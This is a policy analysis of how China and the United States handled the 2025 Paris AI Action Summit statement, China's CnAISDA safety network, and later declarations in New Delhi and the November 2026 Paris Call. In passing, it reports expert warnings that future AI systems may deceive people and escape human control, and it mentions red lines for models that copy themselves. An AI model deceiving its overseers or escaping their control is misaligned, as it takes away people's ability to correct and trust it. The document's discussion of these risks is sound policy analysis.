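Xi and Macron issued a joint statement on AI during Xi's state visit to France from 5 to 7 May 2024, nine months before the summit. The Shanghai news site Kankanews published the full Chinese text as *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024). In the statement's sixth point, China said it was willing to take part in the 2025 summit "and its preparation", and invited France to that year's World AI Conference. Both governments also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration.

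The remaining points are similar to those later made in the Paris statement. France and China agreed that AI must serve the public interest, and that countries should cooperate to close the digital divide, help developing countries and meet the Sustainable Development Goals. They wanted AI systems to be safe, reliable and trustworthy, and governance to build on the work of the UN and UNESCO. They also raised linguistic diversity and the future of work, which had received little attention at Bletchley. They mentioned the Paris Pact, but China promised only to study it.

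The joint statement differs from the Paris statement in some ways. The two presidents mention "sovereignty and fundamental rights" together, as Beijing likes to do, and leave out gender equality and open models. They also say more about the dangers of AI, promising effective measures against both potential and existing risks. But China had already accepted most of the Paris agenda in talks with France alone, when Biden was president and nobody knew the United States would refuse to sign.

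### Testing the possible reasons

The best-supported reason China signed is that it agreed with the statement's content. China had endorsed nearly all the main themes in 2023 and 2024, and the statement supported two aims Lin had named before the summit. The signature would have been easy to predict from these documents.

The statement was non-binding, which clearly made it easier to sign, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because China has declined other non-binding texts on AI. The most useful comparison is a September 2024 document on military AI, issued at a Seoul meeting separate from the AI summit held there that May.

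That meeting, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produced a "Blueprint for Action". South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 supporting states, which agreed that uses of AI in war should comply with international law and that humans should remain responsible, accountable and appropriately involved. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that about 30 of the governments present, including China's, did not back it.

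China had backed a milder "call to action" at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. Officials called the Seoul text more "action-oriented", according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. When reporters asked why China had not supported it, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative and gave no reason, according to Fox News (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that China opted out "likely for strategic reasons", which is plausible but vague.

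Fortune's headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) is misleading, because human control of nuclear weapons was only one part of the blueprint. It was probably not why China refused to sign, since Xi and Biden agreed in Lima two months later that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

All the texts in this table are non-binding:

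| Text | Subject | What it contained on risk | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | Military AI | General call for responsible use | yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI | Severe risks, but no thresholds | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | AI safety | Plan to define thresholds for severe risks | no |
| Seoul military blueprint, September 2024 | Military AI | Risk assessments and human involvement | no |
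| Paris statement, February 2025 | Civil AI | Very little | yes |

China signed the three more general texts and declined the two more specific ones. The military subject alone does not explain this, since China accepted one military text and declined one on civil AI. Hostility to the hosts does not explain it either, because American allies hosted all five meetings. India also declined the military blueprint and then co-chaired the Paris summit, so declining the blueprint did not mean that a government opposed AI governance in general. The pattern suggests that China would have been less willing to sign in Paris if France had included the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds, but five cases are too few to prove a rule, and China may have had a different reason each time.

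China's relationship with France explains the seniority of its delegation better than its decision to sign. The ministry described Zhang's visit as a way of carrying out the presidents' agreement. China also had good reason to court Europe that week. Trump had just imposed a new 10% tariff on Chinese goods, and China's retaliatory tariffs took effect on 10 February, the day Zhang met Macron. Refusing the host's text would have wasted the visit. But good relations with France were probably not enough on their own to make China sign. China did not join the French coalition on sustainable AI or become a founding member of the public interest platform, though France may not have asked it to.

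The contrast with the United States was valuable to China, and Chinese newspapers used it at once, but it is much harder to show that China signed because of it. The press had reported the American objections by 10 February, so China could have known about them before the list of signatories closed. Signing would have been more attractive if China expected it to make the United States look isolated. But China had agreed to most of the content long before, and it had signed alongside the United States at Bletchley. If the United States had signed in Paris, China would very probably have signed too.

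## The Chinese AI safety network presented beside the summit

Chinese specialists talked about the dangers of AI much more directly at side events in Paris than Zhang did in his official speech. Several spoke for a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It links eight existing institutions and has the Chinese government's support, but it has no known power over AI companies.

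### Members and leading people

The network had a website a few days before the summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from Stanford University, gives the eight members from that site:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which do AI research;
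- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry, CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology).

Unlike the network's other members, CCID had done little on AI policy abroad. It already coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, so its role may be to provide administrative support or represent industry.

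The network is centred on Tsinghua University and uses its address and telephone number. Two of the network's best-known figures work there. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be eliminated "if we don't do anything". Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in *Science* that year warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A third, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three gave these warnings before the network existed, so they did not take up the subject to impress a foreign audience in Paris.

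*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the most detailed study of the network, draws on dozens of interviews and traces the idea to the Bletchley summit. Chinese experts saw Britain and the United States launch AI safety institutes there and wanted one too. During 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's institute, and a network spared the government from choosing between them. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a first-hand account of the side events, is more critical of the arrangement. It suggests that the institutions had no common leadership and that the government had not made up its mind.

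China also had a practical reason to create its own AI safety network. It was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, although some Chinese experts joined that network's first meetings. DigiChina thinks this was at least partly because China had no such institute. The organisers may also have wanted only friendly governments as members.

### The launch in Paris

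CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, at an official side event of the summit. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' account, reports that Xue told the audience it was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in dealings with other such institutes. More than 150 people registered.

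The Chinese speakers discussed AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, wanted safety strategies for machines that think like humans, while an official from an industry ministry laboratory described what AI was doing for farms, shops and hospitals. Shen Weixing, a law professor, said that attention to security should help development and never be an excuse to sacrifice it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a foreign guest, gave the bluntest warning in the organisers' account, saying that companies and governments were pursuing human-level AI without enough research on controlling it.

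The network's written proposals were stronger than most of the speeches. In a six-point initiative that Singer and colleagues reprint, it asked for:

1. a global framework with the UN at the centre and an active role for AI safety institutes;
2. joint work against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime;
3. scientific agreement on "red lines", and early warning of systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm;
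4. more sharing of information on safety standards, rules and research;
5. international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
6. help for developing countries with AI safety, including platforms for testing.

The third point addresses a subject that the Paris statement omitted. It also resembles the work on thresholds in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China had not signed. But the English version says that scientists and governments should "set early warning thresholds", while the Chinese version calls for early warning without mentioning thresholds. A foreign reader could therefore think the proposal was more specific than a Chinese reader would. The proposals came from a group of research institutions and did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

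The network's name has a similar difference, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues read this as an effort to suit each audience. The website was in English only.

Two Chinese companies made a more specific promise. Geopolitechs reports that the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, and that the organisers added them to the online list two days before the summit without announcing it.

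### Status, money and testing

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads the university centre Tsinghua CISS, said in Paris that China had set up the network "with government support", according to the centre. The trade news service MLex, in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), called it "semi-governmental". No serving official publicly confirmed the support until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, did so at a conference. It is still unclear which part of the government, if any, supervises the network.

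The British and American institutes, by contrast, were new government bodies set up partly to test models.

| | UK institute | US institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government body | Government body | Network of eight institutions |
| Early resources | £50 million a year and over 100 staff | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | No staff or budget of its own |
| Tests advanced models itself | yes | yes | no |

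The British and American institutes differed less from CnAISDA in legal power than readers might infer from the table. In early 2025 neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. They tested models such as OpenAI's o1 before release because the companies had agreed to it. But both had technical teams whose job was to run the tests, and CnAISDA did not.

Some of CnAISDA's members do have such teams. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory all evaluate models, sometimes for politically unwelcome answers and sometimes for dangers that also worry foreign institutes, such as advice on making chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work can be hard to judge.

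### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

Fu was the network's most visible advocate in Paris. She appeared with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report, on a panel held by the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the "very, very long" report but had not finished it; the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages.

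Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI. Fu argued that people are more likely to find and fix a system's faults when anyone can examine it. She accepted that openness had risks, but was more worried by large companies whose models outsiders cannot inspect. "The lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous," she said. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open systems, but conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

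Each accepted the other's main fact, but they disagreed about which mattered more. Fu has the stronger argument about finding faults. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, study its internal workings and publish the results without asking its maker. The US institute, renamed CAISI, did much of this in 2026 when it evaluated the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open weights still reveal less than open-source software, because a programmer can read software line by line, while nobody fully understands what a model's weights mean. DeepSeek also did not publish R1's training data.

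Her argument is much weaker on repairing faults. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once and shut out people who abuse it. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so an open model has to be safe enough against misuse on the day it is released.

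Fu also compared open models with completely opaque ones, which leaves out a third option. A company can keep its weights private and still let independent testers examine the model before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done with the British and American institutes. This keeps the weights away from criminals but gives up some scrutiny, because a few chosen teams will miss things that thousands of outsiders might find. The importance of that lost scrutiny depends on how much harm the model could do, so Bengio's case grows stronger as models become more capable.

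The network's own initiative fits Bengio's view better than Fu's. It says the world must be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is nearly impossible once a model's weights are public.

Beijing has not settled the question either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi urged the World AI Conference in July 2026 to "encourage open-source" but warned about AI's advance in the same speech. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may govern such models in tiers, which would concede part of Bengio's point while keeping most models open.

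The two agree on much, although the BBC called their exchange heated. In July 2025 both signed the Shanghai Consensus, in which scientists and policy experts warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. Fu had also said in Paris that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She blamed the lack of cooperation on American efforts to block China's technology, a complaint Chinese diplomats also make.

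### What the network has done since

CnAISDA did little in public for five months after Paris. Its first publicised activity was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025, which Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, described in its newsletter *Special Edition*. At the session, the head of CAICT warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

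The session also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Signatories now promised to assess the risk of abuse in dangerous fields and to take part in international discussions. The new text mentioned "frontier" risks without defining them and dropped an earlier reference to AI agents. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by Singer and colleagues, five more companies joined, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. They add that no Chinese company had yet fulfilled the separate Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

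The Shanghai laboratory, a member of the network, produced the most substantial technical work. It and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. They then tested 18 models against the framework, using software from the British institute. CAICT, another member, launched a new round of safety evaluations in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

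In July 2026 the network held a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing and standards. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) records more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. The organisers reported presentations and discussion, but no joint test or agreed standard.

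### An opening or a front

Singer and colleagues see a real but uncertain opportunity, because foreign institutes now know whom to contact in China, and those contacts understand the technology and seem worried about it. This would provide the kind of counterparts whose absence spoiled the first official US-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

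Geopolitechs described "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and doubted that it would matter without authority and resources. This reading is less opposed to that of Singer and colleagues than it seems, since they also think Beijing supports the network mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. The network's experts can be sincere even if their government values it chiefly for diplomacy.

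Joint tests with a foreign institute would be good evidence of an opening for cooperation, but none has come to light. Their absence is weak evidence about Chinese intentions, because the United States put BAAI, a member of the network, on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it makes American institutions wary of technical work with BAAI.

Influence at home is a better test, since foreign governments cannot block it, and here the evidence favours the sceptics. By late 2025 the network still had no staff or budget of its own, and in July 2026 it still described itself as a platform for dialogue and cooperation. The internet regulator, rather than the network, issues China's main AI safety framework. In September 2026 the minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for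 AI risk control system* (2026). People interviewed for the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, and that regulators still care most about information security and content.

Official concern about severe risks has nevertheless grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had warned about loss of control and biological misuse. The network's experts had been giving the same warnings for years and may have helped persuade officials, but officials could have become concerned without them as models grew more capable.

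Geopolitechs predicted in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that China's planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Brazil, founded that organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA held its closed meeting two days later, so it has survived, but with a narrower role among specialists.

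Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI safety directly. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to continue their talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would need people on both sides who can judge how serious an incident is. If Beijing gave that job to the network's evaluators, CnAISDA would have the authority it lacked in Paris.

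## Two later declarations compared with Paris

The United States may have refused the Paris statement because it disliked certain words, because it had some difficulty with France, or because it objects to any international governance of AI. Two later declarations help test these explanations. In February 2026, the United States, Britain and China endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the next in the series. In November 2026, Britain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative, but the United States and China did not.

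### The New Delhi declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune (2026) counted 88 two days after the text came out, so a few probably joined later. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had told reporters he was trying to "maximize the number" and hoped for more than 80 countries, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. A host with that aim has good reason to leave out anything a government might refuse to endorse.

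The list includes Russia, Iran and Cuba as well as China. The United States was evidently willing to endorse a text alongside governments it regards as hostile, so it is even less likely that it refused to sign in Paris because China had signed.

Kratsios, who led the American delegation, spoke on 20 February, the day before the declaration appeared. His statement that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI made headlines, including AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The United States endorsed the declaration, although Common Dreams had reasonably inferred from the speech that it would not.

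Kratsios did not object to all regulation. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that in the same speech he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and described the administration's work with Congress on a national policy. He also urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). This repeated Vance's "partner of choice" offer under a new name and left buyers just as dependent on Washington. India accepted part of the offer during the summit by joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI.

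Kratsios's speech did not change the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. Washington therefore had time to see, before Kratsios spoke, that the declaration contained nothing he would attack.

China's reasons are harder to establish because its government, which gave a brief explanation after Paris, does not appear to have given one for this endorsement. The New Delhi text contains several themes from China's Global AI Governance Initiative, including wider access for developing countries, open-source AI and respect for national sovereignty. But it omits the Paris statement's support for UN work on AI and its mention of China's World AI Conference, both of which China had welcomed. China endorsed the text anyway, so neither was a condition of its support for a broad declaration.

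### How the wording changed

| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title and the priorities | "Affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Sustainability | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" | "Energy efficient AI systems" |
| Safety | AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy"; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI"; "industry-led voluntary measures" |
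| International governance | Coordination of governance; support for two UN bodies | "Shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Human rights | AI that is "human rights based" | Nothing |
| Open models | Open models that comply with national frameworks | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" |

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "safety", "governance", "risk" or "United Nations". It uses "voluntary" ten times. Fortune described the text as built on principles of "inclusive, human-centric AI development", which fairly summarizes what India wanted but is not the declaration's wording.

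Someone seems to have chosen the declaration's headings with care. India had organised the summit around seven working groups, and the declaration has a section for each. Five sections kept their group's name, but "safe and trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". In Paris, the Trump administration had reportedly disliked the word "inclusion", and Vance had pointedly declined to talk about safety. The draft and the final text do not show who asked for the changes, and India may have made them unprompted.

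Much of the Paris statement's substance remained. The endorsers still want poorer countries to have affordable AI, and they still acknowledge that AI puts growing demands on energy and natural resources. The United States accepted both points once India had reworded them, which is fairly good evidence that its objections in Paris were partly to the wording.

The declaration commits governments to even less than the Paris statement did. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects that the working groups produced, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. On security, they say only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. That passage does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

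Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its complaints about the Paris text, since the New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and no more on national security than the Paris text had. Perhaps ministers decided that refusing again was not worth the trouble. The endorsement is also consistent with two suspicions from 2025, that Britain had disliked something in the Paris text as well as what it omitted, and that it found signing easier when the United States signed too.

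### The G7 in Évian

The G7 met in Évian in June 2026, between the two declarations, and leaders reportedly agreed to restrict the most capable models and contain China. Their discussion was about selling and sharing, so it was closer to Vance's less noticed promise in Paris to "close pathways to adversaries" than to his best-known warning, which was about buying from authoritarian suppliers. Macron, who hosted both the Paris and Évian meetings, had wanted in February 2025 to work on AI with everyone, including China. If the press account is right, he and other European leaders had moved some way towards Vance's view of who should have the most powerful systems, though not necessarily towards his view of regulation. But a reported agreement in a discussion is much weaker evidence than a signed text, and it does not show what any of the seven governments then did.

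### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that Macron held on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that about 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part by video.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that it was still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm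 Sakana AI. Among the large American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Google and Meta did not.

#### Outside testing

All the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, along with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The passage addressed to developers is weaker, committing them to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets an institute examine its models before release could sign without changing much, and one that thought a particular test inappropriate would have grounds to decline it.

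The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. If they do, outsiders will find it much easier to compare different companies' models. The tests are supposed to focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration mention none of these.

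Developers make one promise with few qualifications, which is to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. For open-weight models, they only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards and say they want to address it without losing the benefits of openness.

#### Incident alerts

The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. The incidents covered are serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and "precursor signals" of serious harm. Warnings could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments.

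The details are much more cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not create an alert system, set a deadline for reporting incidents or decide who would receive the reports. Governments do commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

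CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair, but the call is far more specific about severe risks than the text governments signed in the same city 21 months earlier.

#### Why the United States and China did not sign

Neither government's reasons are clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the American absence was not a boycott. The two governments had proposed a notification system in September, so neither can have objected to incident alerts in principle.

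Trump and Xi both spoke about AI in Shenzhen ten days later. Trump rejected global regulation because he feared it would hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026). His remarks are the best clue to American thinking. He was not explaining the decision on the Paris Call, but a president with that view would be unlikely to welcome a promise of strict compliance with safety standards, even standards each country sets for itself.

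Xi's remarks make China's absence from the Paris Call more puzzling, because in Shenzhen he called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, a concern the signatories share. China may have disliked the call's association with earlier initiatives. The preamble cites the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul safety commitments and the Évian meeting as groundwork, and China was outside the G7 and had signed none of the governments' texts in Seoul. China may also have been unwilling to accept independent evaluators, or France may not have asked it to sign. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the text of the call but no information about the invitations.

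### Wording, host or governance

| | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
| Host | France, with India | India | France |
| Countries | 58 | 90 | 9 by 10 November |
| Uses "inclusive" and "sustainable" | yes | no | no |
| Supports UN bodies on AI | yes | no | no |
| Specific about severe risks | no | no | yes |
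| US | no | yes | no |
| UK | no | yes | yes |
| China | yes | yes | no |

Wording clearly mattered, but the New Delhi declaration does not show how much. India dropped both the disputed adjectives and the support for UN bodies, so the American endorsement fits both of the main explanations for the refusal in Paris. The US response to a declaration with "inclusive" in its title and no mention of the UN would have distinguished between them, but no government has offered the United States one. The Paris Call contains neither adjective and the United States still did not sign it, which shows only that removing the adjectives is not always enough.

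The choice of host explains these decisions less well. The United States refused both French texts and endorsed the Indian one, and its relations with India were good enough for India to join Pax Silica that week. But India had also co-chaired the Paris summit. Britain refused one French text and signed the other, so its objection cannot have been to France.

If the United States objected to international governance "as such", and that phrase covers every joint text about AI, it would not have endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A narrower objection fits all three decisions. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which supported no international body and asked for no safety measures beyond voluntary ones. It stayed out of one text that backed new UN bodies and another that promised compliance with safety standards. This is the simplest reading, but several others also fit so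 few decisions.

The Paris Call is the harder of the two texts to compare with the 2025 summit declaration. It came from a one-day meeting, held largely by video, and companies signed it alongside governments. Only nine governments were on the list by the next day, so being absent from it was less conspicuous than refusing a text that 58 countries had signed. Germany, Italy and India were also missing, and few people would conclude that they oppose testing AI models. By late 2026, AI models were much more capable than at the summit, so a government's view of safety commitments could have changed in either direction.

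Britain signed the call, a French text with plenty about security, without waiting for the United States. This supports the explanation that New Delhi had made doubtful. Britain may have hesitated briefly, since it was not on the first list of signatories, and 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records the prime minister's part in the discussion without mentioning a signature. Andy Burnham was prime minister by then, so his decision is imperfect evidence of what Keir Starmer's government had wanted in February 2025.

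China's choices match its earlier record of signing general texts and staying out of more specific ones. Its absence from the Paris Call is much weaker evidence of this pattern than a declined invitation would be, because it is not clear that China had the chance to sign.

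## What the split showed about each government's position on AI risk

The two governments were closer on AI risk than the signatures on the Paris statement suggest. They disagreed about the UN and about which countries should have advanced AI, but neither promised other governments anything specific that would make AI safer. The table compares their positions in February 2025, and its last column contains inferences that go beyond what either government said.

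| Point | United States | China | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks stressed | Theft, surveillance and censorship by authoritarian governments; ideological bias; too much regulation | "Security" in general; politicised trade and technology | Washington worried about who holds AI, Beijing about being shut out of it |
| Who should make rules | National governments, with international rules that help companies | All states together, with each free to choose its own policies | Each wanted to protect its own freedom of action |
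| Role of the UN | Not mentioned by Vance | Support for two UN bodies and, in its 2023 initiative, talks on a new institution | Washington did not want the UN involved |
| Sharing technology | With partners, but not adversaries | With all countries, especially poorer ones | Both wanted foreign users for their technology |
| Commitments | None to other governments | A non-binding signature | Neither wanted outsiders checking its AI |

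Vance's views are better documented than Zhang's, because his whole speech is public and China published only summaries of Zhang's, which mention no specific dangers. China had named several in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, including misuse by terrorists and the loss of human control, and had not retracted those concerns. Both governments worried about misuse of AI, but Vance was concerned about hostile governments, while China, in its initiative, was concerned about terrorists and organised crime. These worries are compatible, which mattered in 2026 when the two governments looked for something to discuss.

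Vance wanted the United States to be free to govern AI at home, and he also objected to other governments regulating American companies within those governments' own borders. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green fairly object in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that "America First" is crude nationalism unless other countries may also put themselves first, including in how they regulate speech. China's stated principle that each country may choose its own policies would allow European regulation, though it also shields Chinese censorship from outside criticism.

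The American position on the UN in February 2025 is inferred from one unnamed official's account of the talks and from Trump's orders on other UN bodies. China has publicly supported the UN. This also suits Beijing, since developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and many are on good terms with China.

Vance and Zhang both offered AI to other countries. Vance's offer was for partners who would buy American and avoid authoritarian suppliers. Zhang attached no such conditions, but China had an interest in opposing restrictions on technology because it was the main target of American chip controls.

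Vance's firmest promise was about hostile governments that use AI against other countries. "This administration will block such efforts full stop," he said, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Because he made the promise in a speech, other governments could not invoke it as an agreement. China signed an agreed text, but it required almost nothing of China.

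### The claim that Washington left safety to Beijing

Alexandra Reeve Givens found it "stunning" that the Americans had left talk of safe AI to the Chinese, and she was largely right about what each side said in Paris. Vance dismissed the subject and the administration did not send its safety testers, while Chinese specialists presented CnAISDA and asked for red lines at a side event.

China did not take over the practical work. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports that ten countries and the EU had promised in Seoul to set up AI safety institutes and connect them in a network, and that China attended but abstained. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada then launched institutes. These countries and Britain were much better placed than China to continue the testing that the US was neglecting. The American institute also survived, under another name.

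Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blames the French hosts for a different failure, that of not helping to negotiate the agreements that the United States and China "so desperately" need. That is a lot to expect of France, because the Trump administration was three weeks old and a meeting of 100 countries is a poor place to settle a dispute between two of them. Xi and Biden had reached their agreement on nuclear weapons and AI in a bilateral meeting, and Xi and Trump later also dealt with each other bilaterally.

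### How much a signature could prove

If the Future of Life Institute was right that the statement was too vague to be worth signing, China's signature shows very little about how it views severe risk.

A signature is evidence of concern only if a concerned government was more likely to sign than an indifferent one. The Paris statement was non-binding and hardly mentioned severe risk, so an indifferent government could easily sign it. A very concerned government might have refused, as the institute recommended. Britain did refuse, and said it did so for security reasons.

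Faisal Lalani, a research fellow at the Global Center on AI Governance, was more hopeful in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). He was pleasantly surprised that so few countries had declined to sign the statement, and thought this showed how aware most of the world is of the dangers AI poses to public institutions and human rights. This inference is more defensible than one about catastrophic risk would be, because the statement does cover human rights. But it is weak for China, whose own use of AI is hard to reconcile with the statement's language on human rights.

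The American refusal to sign is stronger evidence of American views than the Chinese signature is of Chinese views. A government that rejects a text that commits it to nothing annoys the host and attracts bad publicity, so it probably has a real objection. The reported American objections were to the UN, inclusion and sustainability, so the refusal is good evidence of American views on multilateralism but only weak evidence of their views on AI risk.

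### Development first, and a contest over who leads

Several observers thought the summit was mainly about economic and political power. If they were right, Washington and Beijing both put developing AI ahead of limiting its risks, and their main disagreement was over who should lead. The advisory firm DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) comes closest to this view. It describes "more competition than coordination" in Paris and treats both Macron's promotion of France and Vance's attack on European rules as economic nationalism. Laura Caroli of CSIS wrote that AI had increasingly become a source of geopolitical competition, and Lalani called it "a proxy for geopolitical power".

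There is much evidence that both governments put development first. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. Zhang, who runs industrial policy at home, also put development first in his offer. The evidence that both wanted to lead in AI is stronger for the United States. Vance said outright that the United States intended to stay ahead, while Zhang did not claim the lead for China. It is reasonable to infer that Beijing wanted the lead, given the effort China put into its Shanghai conference and the world AI organisation it later founded there.

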